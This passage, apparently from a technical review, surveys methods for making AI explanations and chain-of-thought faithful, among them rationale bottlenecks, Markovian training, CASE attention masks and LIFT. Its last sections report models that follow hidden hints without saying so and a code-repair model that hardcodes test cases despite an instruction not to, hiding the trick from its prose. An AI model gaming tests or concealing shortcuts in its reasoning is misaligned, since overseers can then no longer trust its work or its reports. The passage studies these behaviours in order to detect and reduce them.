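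The guarantee is only that the predictor does not receive the unselected text. The generator still reads the whole review, and any word can influence what it selects. In Jacovi and Goldberg's film review, the predictor never received "Iran", but that word caused the generator to select "disappointed". Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH cannot explain why the extractor chose a snippet or how the classifier uses it. A selection may even encode the label without expressing it. In an example from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, a model correctly classified a beer review as negative from a single dash.

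The selection may also omit some of the evidence for the label. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, give the example "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much." Either half is enough to predict a positive label, so once the generator has selected one, adding the other barely reduces the loss. Leaving out the second half is faithful because the predictor did not use it, but a reader can't infer that the rest of the review contains no evidence for the label.

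### How generator and predictor lock each other in

Joint training can also get stuck on a poor selection, which Yu and colleagues call interlocking. The predictor trains only on text that the generator selects, so it may perform badly on a better passage that the generator hasn't selected. In that case, training doesn't teach the generator to select that passage.

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with an input of two sentences, A and B, where A is the more informative. With their numbers, the loss for each combination is:

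| | Predictor has learned A | Predictor has learned B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects A | 1 | 10 |
| Generator selects B | 20 | 2 |

Suppose training begins with a generator that selects B and a predictor that has learned B, giving a loss of 2. The loss rises to 10 if only the generator changes and to 20 if only the predictor changes. Reaching the lowest loss, 1, requires both to change together.

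Moving gradually does not help. If the generator selects A with probability π, a predictor that has learned A has an expected loss of π + 20(1 − π) = 20 − 19π, and one that has learned B has an expected loss of 10π + 2(1 − π) = 2 + 8π. If training always finds the better of these predictors, the loss starts at 2 when π is zero, climbs to about 7.3 when π is two-thirds, and falls to 1 when π is one. Gradient descent that starts with π below two-thirds therefore leads back to always selecting B.

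Yu and colleagues prove a general version. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is linear in the selection probabilities. The loss under the best predictor is the minimum of many such linear functions, so it is concave. Its local minima can therefore lie at the corners, where the generator always makes the same choice. But concavity does not always create a trap. If a single predictor could learn both sentences, with a loss of 1 on A and 2 on B, the curve would be 2 − π, which slopes down all the way to A. Interlocking is a danger when the predictor cannot learn both sentences well or has so far trained almost entirely on the wrong one.

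To produce interlocking deliberately, Yu and colleagues first trained the predictor on only the opening sentence of each beer review, which usually describes appearance. They then trained the generator and predictor together to classify the aroma rating. The final generator selected the opening sentence in 14.5 percent of test reviews when the first stage lasted 10 passes through the data, and in 80.5 percent when it lasted 20.

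In a second experiment, they inserted a comma or a full stop at the start of each review as a clue to the label. When the clue was right 70 percent of the time, the generator mostly selected sentences about aroma. When it was right 80 percent of the time, the generator selected the opening sentence in 99.9 percent of reviews. The F1 score for overlap with human highlights fell from 63.4 to 3.4 percent, but accuracy fell only from 84.7 to 83.3 percent, so someone monitoring accuracy alone would barely have noticed the change.

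The exclusion guarantee still holds here, since the predictor used only the opening sentence. Dai and Goebel defend such explanations. They argue that if a model predicts cancer from the name of a hospital in a radiology report, an explanation that shows the hospital's name is truthful and warns the reader that the prediction may be unreliable. The objection to interlocking is that it leaves the model with worse evidence than it could have found.

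Yu and colleagues' remedy, A2R, adds a predictor that receives all of the text, weighted by the generator's selection probabilities. The generator learns from this added predictor, and a penalty keeps the added predictor's outputs close to those of the predictor that sees only the selection. After training, they discard the added predictor, so the bottleneck still applies in use. With the clue at 80 percent, A2R selected the opening sentence in 29.8 percent of the aroma reviews. For palate, however, it still selected opening sentences 97 percent of the time after 20 passes on them. FRESH avoids the problem because its extractor never learns from the final classifier. *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (2024) also splits the two optimisation problems and searches for a generator with a genetic algorithm instead of gradient descent.

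### Markovian training

An extracted explanation can only repeat parts of the input, so it is of little use for a calculation whose intermediate results aren't in the question. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) applies the bottleneck to reasoning text that a language model writes itself. The name comes from Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state. Here, the model predicts the answer from the reasoning text, without access to the question. In the version published in 2026, the main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

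One network acts as both generator and predictor. It reads the question x and writes a text e of limited length. The researchers then remove the question, and the network assigns a probability to the correct answer y* with only e in view. A frozen copy of the original model, p₀, writes its own text e₀ and scores the answer in the same way. The reward is the difference:

R = ln p(y*|e) − ln p₀(y*|e₀)

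If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 after its text, and the frozen model gives it 0.15, then R is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms).

The expected reward is Σₑ p(e|x) R(e), and both factors depend on the same parameters, so the product rule gives two gradient terms:

∇E[R] = E[R ∇ln p(e|x) + ∇ln p(y*|e)]

The term with R, like Lei and colleagues' update for the generator, makes the model more likely to write texts that earned a high reward. The other term keeps the text fixed and makes the model better at getting the answer from it. Standard policy-gradient training omits this term because it treats the reward as independent of the model's parameters.

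For each question, the model writes several texts. Training subtracts the average reward of the group from each text's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a standardised score A. The full loss for one text is

loss = −A ln p(e|x) − A + 0.1 D(p(·|x)‖p₀(·|x))

Training treats A as a constant in the product A ln p(e|x), but differentiates through ln p(y*|e) in the separate term −A. All the texts in a group share one question and one score from the frozen model, so subtracting the group's average cancels that score. In the algorithm as published, the frozen model's score therefore affects the reported reward but not the updates.

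The frozen model does influence training through the KL penalty, which has a weight of 0.1. The penalty keeps the distribution of reasoning texts close to what the original model would write, which discourages the model being trained from developing a private code.

The length limit affects tasks differently. On Wikipedia articles, the model reads 200 tokens (words or fragments of words), writes up to 50, and must predict the next 100 from what it wrote, so it has to compress. On question-answering tasks, it may write between 50 and 150 tokens, which is longer than the answer and sometimes long enough to hold the question too. Viteri and colleagues argue that the model still needs this text for its reasoning, because it cannot reliably work out a hard answer while reading the question. This argument is less convincing for questions the model can answer at once, because it could simply write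 the answer into e.

Given fifteen numbers to add, the original model wrote general advice about adding numbers in groups and ran out of tokens before calculating anything. The trained model wrote "1 + 47 = 48. 48 + 35 = 83" and continued to the correct total of 761.

### Accuracy with and without the question

Viteri and colleagues also trained a comparison model in the same way, except that it could see the question when it answered. The table shows accuracy in percent. GSM8K and SVAMP contain math word problems, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

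| Task | Before training | Answer from e alone | Answer from x and e |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| SVAMP | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Arithmetic | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Mean | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 |

Withholding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, but nearly three-quarters of that drop came from MMLU. On ARC-Challenge, SVAMP and arithmetic, the differences are smaller than the statistical uncertainty. The large gains over the untrained model probably overstate how much reasoning the model learned. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25 percent, which is more than the untrained model scored. Some of the improvement must come from learning to produce a usable answer within the limit.

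The bottlenecked model's lower score on GSM8K may come more from the training method than from the bottleneck. When Viteri and colleagues removed the ∇ln p(y*|e) term, the bottlenecked model reached 62.2 percent, close to the 63.3 percent reached by the model that saw the question. A variant that trained only on texts with unusually high rewards reached 61.6 percent. The gradient term helped elsewhere, raising arithmetic from 81 to 98 percent and the mean from 62.0 to 66.6. Both variants did worse than the full method on MMLU.

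Training did not always work with other models. Qwen3 4B, a smaller model from Alibaba, improved from 13.0 to 71.6 percent on GSM8K but only from 0 to 0.5 percent on arithmetic, where Llama had done best.

### Corrupting and transferring the reasoning

To measure how far each model relied on its text, Viteri and colleagues corrupted the text by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting off the beginning or end. On Wikipedia passages, corruption reduced the log-probability of the correct continuation by an average of 0.60 nats more in the bottlenecked model than in the comparison model. The gap grew from 0.24 nats when they corrupted a fifth of the text to 0.98 when they corrupted all of it.

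On the question-answering tasks, damaging the text lowered the bottlenecked model's accuracy more than the comparison model's, by 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. Part of this gap is expected from the design, because the bottlenecked model cannot see the question and has no other source of information when its text is damaged. The results are more informative about the comparison model, which could see the question. Its smaller losses suggest that it often got part of the answer from the question.

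Arithmetic was the exception, since the bottleneck did not make the model more fragile. The bottlenecked model lost 1.5 points less than the comparison model. Both began at about 98 percent, and each lost roughly half of its correct answers when a fifth of the characters were replaced. Viteri and colleagues suggest that the conflict between an intact question and a garbled calculation may have confused the comparison model. Either way, that model already depended on its written steps, presumably because adding fifteen numbers without them is too hard. Fu and colleagues found that GPT-4 also depended on its reasoning for multiplication, even with the question in view. A bottleneck adds the least reliance on written steps when the task is already too hard to do without them.

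Sensitivity to corruption would also be high if the text were a private code, so Viteri and colleagues tested whether other models could use it. They gave Llama's reasoning on GSM8K to Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. As Llama's training went on, all three models, like Llama itself, assigned a higher probability to the correct answer. The researchers conclude that the text contains ordinary reasoning, since GPT-2 should be unable to decode anything sophisticated.

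This is good evidence that the texts aren't in a code only Llama can read, but weaker evidence that the other models follow the reasoning. In one example, the task is to find how much more the largest frog weighs than the smallest, given that the largest weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest. Llama divides 120 by 10, subtracts 12 from 120, and concludes that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more. Another model could get 108 from the last sentence and ignore the rest, so better transfer might mean only that more of the texts end with the right answer.

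Viteri and colleagues claim that the answer can be recovered from the text alone, not that the text shows how the network arrived at it. The network might work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification that happens to be correct. They think the KL penalty and the length limit make this unlikely in practice, but they do not claim full faithfulness, and they leave studies with human readers to future work. The constraint ensures completeness but not sufficiency, which the training only encourages. The model scored 57.1 percent on GSM8K, so many of the texts did not lead it to the correct answer.

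### When withholding the input is costly

The loss in accuracy depends on what e leaves out. An ideal predictor that saw x would have an average loss of H(y*|x), and one that saw only e would have H(y*|e). Since the generator produces e from x, knowing both is no better than knowing x, and the difference is

H(y*|e) − H(y*|x) = I(x;y*|e)

The same expression was zero for the model's prediction y because the prediction depends on the input only through the explanation. The correct label, however, may depend on parts of the input that the explanation omits. In the earlier example, if "positive" means that a reviewer praised both the food and the service, an explanation that covers only the food leaves out half a bit of information about the label per review.

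The drop in performance should therefore be small when the input is repetitive. FRESH's F1 fell by only 0.01 on film reviews that averaged 728 words, of which its classifier saw 30 percent. On the single sentences, which averaged 17 words, the classifier saw 20 percent, or about three words, and F1 fell by 0.09. The drop should also be small when e can hold everything the model needs. In the arithmetic example, the written steps repeat all fifteen numbers from the question, so the model loses no information when the question is removed. The drop on MMLU is harder to explain. Its questions cover many subjects, so a short text may often omit a detail or an answer option that the model needs, but ARC-Challenge is also multiple-choice, with an even tighter limit of 50 tokens, and the bottleneck caused no measurable drop there.

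Real generators also fail to find the best explanation of a given length, which lowers accuracy further. Dai and Goebel measured the drop in accuracy with models of different sizes. On IMDB film reviews, the largest model, BERT Base, fell only from 91.4 to 91.2 percent when its predictor received a tenth of the tokens. The drop was larger for images. When image classifiers sorted pictures into 20 broad classes from 15 percent of each image, the largest fell from 94.7 to 83.0 percent and the smallest from 90.3 to 64.5.

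On an easier image task with ten classes, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 96.8 to 79.7 percent when it saw only 15 percent of the image. Dai and Goebel then trained it to imitate the largest model's selections and predictions, and its accuracy recovered to 93.6 percent, so most of the loss was avoidable without showing it more of the image. Some of the recovery may come from imitating the predictions, since on IMDB the same method raised small models above their own accuracy with the full text.

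A longer explanation reduces the loss of accuracy. When Dai and Goebel varied the target share of the image from 5 to 75 percent, accuracy generally rose with it. But the predictor is guaranteed not to use only the parts that the generator leaves out, so when it receives three-quarters of an image, the guarantee covers just the remaining quarter.

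## Penalising the bypass while the input stays visible

Withholding the input makes an explanation complete but can lower accuracy, as it did for Viteri and colleagues on MMLU. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds that a dataset usually gives one correct answer per question, but many reasoning texts could lead to it. If the text alone has to determine the answer from the start of training, the generator may therefore learn to write the answer and little else. The question also helps the predictor interpret the text. Reasoning that ends "so the second option is right" is useless to a predictor that cannot see the options. Designers of language models therefore usually keep x visible and discourage the bypass in other ways.

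In principle, the loss could penalise any difference between the prediction with x and the prediction without it:

loss = −log p(y\*|x,e) + λ D(p(y|x,e)‖p(y|e))

With λ at zero this is ordinary training, and as λ grows it approaches a bottleneck. But no finite λ removes a useful bypass completely. Suppose e is uninformative, so p(y|e) gives each label 0.5, while the review points to a label that is correct 90 percent of the time. Without the penalty, the predictor should give that label a probability of 0.9. With λ = 1 the best probability is about 0.71, and with λ = 10 it is about 0.54. It never reaches 0.5 because a small departure from p(y|e) improves the likelihood in proportion to its size, while the divergence grows only with the square of its size.

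Most researchers have used less direct objectives. The mildest train the answer to respond to changes in e, which strengthens the route through the explanation but does not penalise the bypass.

### Training answers to follow altered reasoning

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30 percent of the time when they replaced its reasoning with reasoning towards a different conclusion. On mathematics problems, it often treated the altered steps as mistakes and continued with correct ones. This helps accuracy, but it means the altered text did not determine the answer.

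Their method, FRODO, uses two small language models. The generator learns to prefer correct reasoning over irrelevant reasoning and over counterfactual reasoning, which leads to a different answer. The predictor reads both the question and the reasoning. One question is "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" The correct reasoning, e, makes Poseidon a god of the sea and Vulcan a god of fire, so the answer y\* is no. The counterfactual reasoning, e′, makes Vulcan a god of the sea, so the answer y′ is yes. The predictor trains on both:

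−log p(y\*|x,e) − log p(y′|x,e′)

Since the question is the same in both terms, a predictor that ignored the reasoning would do badly on at least one of them. Paul and colleagues added a third term because they wanted the correct answer's score, before conversion to a probability, to be higher after the correct reasoning than after the counterfactual reasoning, by a margin of one. If d is the first score minus the second, the loss max(0, 1 − d) would achieve this. The paper prints max(0, d + 1), which would lower d instead of raising it, so the sign is probably a mistake.

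With a three-billion-parameter predictor, counterfactual reasoning lowered FRODO's accuracy by 39.9 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The drop was 32.2 points for a model trained on reasoning without the extra losses, and 34.6 for FRODO without the counterfactual term. On QuaRel, another question-answering dataset, FRODO's advantage was only two points.

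None of these terms penalises using x. Wang and colleagues later trained newer models with FRODO and tested them by replacing the question while keeping the reasoning fixed. On ARC-Challenge, this changed 32.4 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers before training and 8.6 percent after. For Qwen3 8B, the share rose from 38.2 to 46.6 percent.

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measured reliance one reasoning step at a time and trained on the results. The model first writes a reasoning text and an answer. For each step, the method finds an irrelevant fact on a similar subject, from a collection of about 350,000 arithmetic equations and general facts, and the model rewrites that fact in the style of the original step. The model then continues from the altered step, which gives a new text e′. The step's score is the drop in the log-probability of the original answer:

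s = ln p(y|x,e) − ln p(y|x,e′)

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the score is ln 8, or about 2.1.

Fine-tuning uses the altered texts with scores between 0.5 and 8. The model has usually ignored the alteration or corrected itself in texts below that range, and texts above it are usually incoherent. The loss covers only the text after the altered step and gives more weight to texts with higher scores. The model therefore learns to let a false step affect its later reasoning without learning to write false steps.

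To preserve accuracy, the method also appends the correct answer to the higher-scoring texts, which seems to work against its purpose. If the original answer was correct, the model learns to give it even though the altered reasoning has made it less likely. The easiest way to do that is to take the answer from x. The figures for Qwen3 8B on GSM8K are consistent with this. As Swaroop and colleagues increased the weight on the answer, accuracy rose but reliance on the steps fell.

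| Weight on the answer | Average score of the steps | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.14 | 39.2 |
| Half | 1.81 | 81.7 |
| Full | 1.33 | 86.7 |

Even at full weight, the average score was more than twice the baseline's 0.58. On StrategyQA, the score rose from 0.09 to 0.45. This comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because Swaroop and colleagues had fine-tuned the baseline on final answers without any reasoning, which may have taught it to rely on reasoning less. They report no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50 to 41 percent, and their error ranges for the two figures do not overlap.

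Two checks used edits that did not appear in training. One replaced a step but kept all the later steps, and the other cut the text off before the step. In both checks, the probability of the original answer fell further after LIFT than before, for all three models and all three datasets. The models had therefore learned more than a reaction to one kind of edit.

Reacting to replaced steps may not always make the explanation better. In one example, the model has to decide whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of fast dance music, at a funeral. The question supplies the relevant facts, including that funerals are sombre and typically involve no dancing. Before LIFT, replacing any step had no effect on the answer. Afterwards, the model wrote almost the same reasoning, but each replacement made its answer about 20 times less likely. This counts as faithfulness under the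 score, although a careful reasoner might ignore an irrelevant sentence when the question already makes the answer obvious.

*Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (2025) adds a similar test to the loss. During training, the method changes an operator in the reasoning, such as a plus to a minus, and penalises the model if it still gives its original answer. This improved scores on the paper's own measure of sensitivity by up to 70 percentage points. Like LIFT, the method acts on the path from e to y and has no loss term for the predictor's use of x.

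### Four losses against the bypass

CASE trains the answer to follow changes in the reasoning and also to ignore changes in the question. Each ordinary training example consists of a question x, reasoning e and the correct answer y\*. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, wrote the reasoning, and Wang and colleagues kept only examples in which it reached the correct answer. They then made three altered versions of each example and added up four losses:

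- Standard: −log p(e|x) − log p(y\*|x,e)
- Counterfactual reasoning: −log p(y′|x,e′)
- Misleading question: −log p(y\*|x′,e)
- Empty question: −log p(y\*|∅,e)

In the counterfactual version, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes reasoning e′ that leads to a wrong answer y′, and the model being trained learns to give that answer. The misleading question x′ is the original question plus "An MIT professor believes the answer is" and a wrong option. The empty version removes the question but keeps any answer options. Only the standard loss trains the model to write reasoning, so it never learns to produce the counterfactual texts.

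Wang and colleagues connect each altered version to an information bound. The empty question gives the bound that also holds for a strict bottleneck, I(e;y\*) ≥ H(y\*) − loss. For counterfactual reasoning, the bound is

I(e;y|x) ≥ H(y|x) − loss

where the data contain each question with both its original and its counterfactual reasoning. If the two are equally common, the question leaves one bit of uncertainty about which answer to give. A predictor that ignores e has a loss of at least one bit, so the bound guarantees nothing. A predictor that follows e perfectly has no loss, and the bound is then one bit.

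These two bounds describe the training data, where the reasoning texts and the information they carry are fixed. Lowering the loss means the predictor has learned to extract that information, but it does not prove that the predictor relies on e when the question would also reveal the answer.

The misleading question concerns the bypass itself. For a given explanation, let x and x′ be two inputs drawn independently from those that could accompany it. Then

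I(x;y|e) ≤ E[D(p(y|x,e)‖p(y|x′,e))]

If every such pair of inputs leads to the same prediction, the right-hand side is zero and there is no bypass. CASE trains the model to give the correct answer under both the original and the misleading question, which makes the two predictions more alike but does not minimise this divergence directly. The bound averages over all the questions that could accompany e, while the training adds one kind of sentence to one question, so a predictor could learn to ignore professors' opinions and still take its answer from the rest of the question.

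### The attention mask

CASE therefore also blocks the bypass when the trained model is in use. In a transformer, each position in the text collects information from earlier positions by attention. It gives every earlier position a score and converts the scores into weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢₖ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives position j, and zᵢⱼ is the score. Once the model moves from its reasoning to its answer, CASE sets zᵢⱼ to minus infinity wherever i is in the answer and j is in the question. This makes αᵢⱼ zero in every layer, so the answer cannot get information directly from the question.

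This is weaker than a bottleneck. The model wrote the reasoning while it could see the question, and the answer has access to the hidden states that this produced, the internal vectors at each position of the reasoning text. Writing hₑ for these vectors, the mask guarantees

p(y|x,hₑ) = p(y|hₑ)

A bottleneck would guarantee the same equation with the text e in place of hₑ. Like the internal vectors of highlighted words, hₑ can carry information from the rest of the input. If e is "The food was wonderful", hₑ may also encode that the service was poor. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that information about the question remains in the hidden states, and they count it as part of the route through the reasoning.

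*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng et al., 2026) shows how much information can travel this way. The researchers trained models to divide long reasoning into blocks, summarise each block, and continue with the block masked so that only the summary remained visible. The model computed the stored vectors for each summary while it could still see the full block. When the researchers recomputed those vectors without the blocks, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell by 15 percentage points, although the text of the summaries was the same. They could also recover from the vectors information that the summaries did not mention. The hidden information here came from earlier reasoning, but the question in CASE can leave traces by the same mechanism.

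In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) offer more equivocal evidence. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve GSM8K problems step by step, and separately asked it for the answer alone. They then copied the hidden state from one word of the reasoning into the answer-only run. For 99.5 percent of the problems, at least one such transfer led to the correct answer, compared with 84.6 percent when the model wrote out its reasoning and 8.7 percent when it did not. When they replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same size, only 20.7 percent still led to the correct answer.

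The 99.5 percent is generous, because each problem allowed a transfer from every word at about half of the model's layers. The run that received the state could also still see the question and write out new steps, so a successful state may have prompted the model to reason, without containing the answer. States from verbs succeeded about three times as often as states from the numbers in a calculation, which fits this interpretation. In a follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), rotating a single hidden state made the model reason in far fewer tokens, and it wrote out steps only for questions that required them.

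### What the mask and the losses contributed

Wang and colleagues evaluated CASE with four tests on 500 questions from each dataset. Each test gives a score from zero to one.

- **Filler tokens:** replace the reasoning with dots and count how often the answer changes.
- **Early answering:** cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and record whether the answer already matches the final one. The score is high if the answers match only near the end.
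- **Controlled indirect effect:** keep the question, substitute counterfactual reasoning, and count how often the answer changes.
- **Controlled direct effect:** keep the reasoning, substitute a question with a different correct answer, and count how often the answer changes. Here a low score is better, since a change suggests a bypass.

The combined score is the geometric mean of the filler score, the early-answering score, the indirect score, and one minus the direct score. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

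| Version | Accuracy (%) | Filler tokens | Early answering | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 92.2 | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 | 0.165 |
| Losses only | 94.6 | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 | 0.217 |
| Mask only | 93.4 | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 | 0.627 |
| Losses and mask | 94.4 | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.646 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the mask, which requires no training. The losses reduced the direct effect by about a third, but substituting the question still changed the answer in 23 percent of cases. They hardly affected the results of the filler test. None of the four losses covers questions whose reasoning is missing, so nothing discouraged the model from answering them directly.

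The untrained model's scores also show why a single test can mislead. Replacing its reasoning with counterfactual reasoning changed 96.2 percent of its answers, but replacing it with dots changed only 4.2 percent. The model could answer these easy questions without any reasoning, yet it followed the reasoning when it conflicted with the question.

The mask's scores need the same caution as the corruption tests on Markovian training, because they follow largely from the design. When dots replace the reasoning and the answer cannot attend to the question, the model has little left but the answer options. Random guessing among four options would change the answer about three-quarters of the time, so a filler score of 0.610 is roughly what one would expect from any model under this mask. The near-zero direct effect has a similar explanation. Accuracy did not fall, which is more informative. The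 reasoning positions evidently held the information needed for the answer, whether in the words or in the hidden states behind them.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the words from that of the hidden states by deleting the question and having the model answer from the text alone. Accuracy on ARC-Easy was almost the same, at 93.8 percent, but the combined score fell to 0.374. They attribute the difference to the loss of the original hidden states, but the individual scores are hard to reconcile with that explanation. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed only 37.4 percent of answers, so a model with neither question nor reasoning apparently kept its answer most of the time. Substituting a different question changed 20.2 percent of answers, even though the model should not have seen the question. Until someone explains these figures, the comparison is weak evidence that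 masking is more faithful than deletion.

StrategyQA posed a different problem because its questions require a true-or-false judgement, and the same reasoning can support either answer depending on the proposition. For example, the facts that Poseidon ruled the sea and Vulcan ruled fire make "they are similar" false and "they are different" true. If the mask hides the whole question, the model may reason correctly but lack the information to choose an answer. Wang and colleagues therefore masked only 80 percent of the question's tokens on this dataset, which gave 76.6 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent under a full mask.

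The direct effect nevertheless rose, from 0.382 in the untrained model to 0.480 with the losses and the mask. With the losses alone, it had fallen to 0.226. The combined score does not reveal the increase in the direct effect, because gains on the other tests raised that score from 0.543 to 0.723.

The direct effect also grew as the mask covered more of the question, reaching 0.650 under a full mask. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of keeping to the right true-or-false decision without the question. But uncertainty alone cannot produce a figure this high, because two independent guesses with the same probability of "true" differ at most half the time. Unless many of the outputs were neither true nor false, the substituted question must have influenced the answer, and under a full mask it could do so only through the hidden states behind the unchanged reasoning text.

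### Measuring both routes

Jia and colleagues apply restrictions of this kind during reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. To see whether they work, they track sufficiency, completeness and necessity throughout training, and measure sufficiency by the entropy of the answer under their reference model. For the other two properties, attention masks hide either x or e from the answer, and the metric is the divergence that results:

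direct effect = D(p(y|x,e)‖p(y|e))

necessity = D(p(y|x,e)‖p(y|x))

A complete explanation should have a low direct effect, and a necessary one should have a high necessity value. As in CASE, the mask hides x but leaves the hidden states behind e in place, so this direct effect doesn't include any influence that passes through them.

A second pair of metrics uses gradients. Let gₜ be the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the vector that represents token t. It estimates how much a tiny change to that token would affect the answer. The metrics are the shares of the total that fall on the question and on the reasoning:

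direct effect = Σ gₜ over x / Σ gₜ over all tokens

necessity = Σ gₜ over e / Σ gₜ over all tokens

Changes to the question can affect the answer through the hidden states behind e, so the gradient metric counts some of the influence that the mask misses. But apart from the small part that goes to the answer's own tokens, one of the metric's two shares can rise only if the other falls, so they are not independent evidence. A longer explanation may also receive a larger share simply because it has more tokens.

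To validate the metrics, Jia and colleagues compared two models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, after adding hints to the prompts. They kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer and asked four other language models whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The reasoning acknowledged it in 89.4 percent of cases for Qwen3 8B and 54.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. A good metric should therefore rate Qwen3 as more faithful.

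The entropy and gradient metrics ranked the two models correctly, but the divergence metric for necessity ranked them in the wrong order, because hiding the reasoning changed Qwen3's answers less. Jia and colleagues conclude that this metric is biased and unreliable on its own. The bias may arise because reasoning that openly repeats a hint adds nothing the prompt doesn't already contain, so the hint is still visible when the reasoning is masked. The validation is also limited because it ranks only two models, and a metric unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking them correctly.

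The divergence metrics can also mislead when the model is nearly certain of its answer. Suppose a model gives one of two answers a probability of one percent with x visible and one in a million with x hidden. It almost always gives the other answer in both cases, yet the divergence is about 0.12 bits. On a model trained on code repair, the divergence metric for the direct effect rose and fell erratically with the entropy of the answer, while the gradient metric varied more smoothly. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on gradients.

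### Changing the reinforcement-learning update

As in Markovian training, Jia and colleagues' update makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. The reward here comes from an automatic check of the answer. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model got it from the reasoning or directly from the question, so training can strengthen either way of answering.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, change the reward itself, favouring reasoning from which another model can predict the answers. Jia and colleagues leave the responses and rewards as they are and change only how the model learns from them. They tried four versions:

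- **Update mask:** when computing the update, block attention from the answer to the question. The model writes its responses with full attention, so it learns under conditions that differ from those in which it answers.
- **Gradient mask:** compute the prediction with full attention, but stop the learning signal from passing through the attention scores between answer and question. This avoids the mismatch, and the model can still use the connections it already has.
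- **Reasoning-only gradients:** leave the prediction unchanged, but let only the positions of the reasoning text contribute directly to changes in the parameters. Jia and colleagues call this CoT Gradient.
- **Adversarial perturbation:** find a small change to the question's hidden states that increases the loss, apply it, and compute the update with the change in place. A shortcut that depends on fine details of the question then becomes less reliable.

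For the gradient mask, let G equal one for a connection from answer to question and zero for any other connection. The score z becomes

z̃ = sg(Gz) + (1 − G)z

where sg, for "stop gradient", leaves a number unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing the update. The value of z̃ always equals z, so the model's predictions stay the same.

The reasoning-only version applies the same device to the parameters. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix of weights W, and m is one at reasoning positions and zero elsewhere, the output is

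(m·h)W + ((1 − m)·h) sg(W) + b

where b is a constant vector that the layer adds. Again the output does not change, but only the reasoning positions can alter W.

All four versions influence which route the model learns to use, but none restricts it after training. The question remains fully visible when the model answers.

### Shortcuts that became visible

The first experiment used arithmetic problems with the hint "A Stanford professor guessed" followed by a number, which was correct 75 percent of the time. A small model, Gemma 3 1B, could score about 75 percent by repeating the guess, and most training methods levelled off near that figure. Under standard training, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, but its reasoning seldom contained the hinted number. All four modified updates made the number appear in the reasoning much more often. With reasoning-only gradients, the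 model was also clearly more accurate when the hint was wrong, so the shortcut became less common as well as more visible.

The number's appearance in the reasoning is weak evidence of disclosure, because any reasoning that reaches the hinted answer contains it, even when the hint is right and the reasoning works out the answer correctly. A more informative test changed the number in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared the effects on the answer. After standard training, changing the prompt had the larger effect. With the update mask, the gradient mask or reasoning-only gradients, changing the reasoning had about as large an effect or a larger one. The answer had come to depend on the number in the reasoning, though the reasoning might still not say that it came from the professor.

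In the second experiment, Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs. The reward depended only on tests visible in the prompt, so a model could earn it by writing a lookup table of the test inputs and their expected outputs, without repairing anything. Under every method, the 4-billion-parameter model soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32 percent of the hidden ones, and lookup tables became more common. This is unsurprising, since a lookup table earned the same reward as a genuine repair under all of the methods.

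After standard training, the model wrote the table but almost never mentioned it first in its reasoning, and the gradient mask did not improve this. With the other three updates, the table frequently appeared in the reasoning too, most consistently with reasoning-only gradients. The larger model showed the same pattern.

The reasoning can contain a table of test cases without an admission that the model is hardcoding them. In an example that Jia and colleagues print, the prompt includes an instruction not to hardcode the test inputs. The reasoning from the three more transparent models contains complaints about unhandled inputs or wrong ranges, followed by the phrase "a corrected version" and a list of the test cases. The trick is noticeable in the code but not in the prose.

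The third experiment tested whether the effect carries over to shortcuts absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, one in the standard way and the other with reasoning-only gradients. Both reached similar accuracy. The researchers then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems, and both versions followed them at similar rates.

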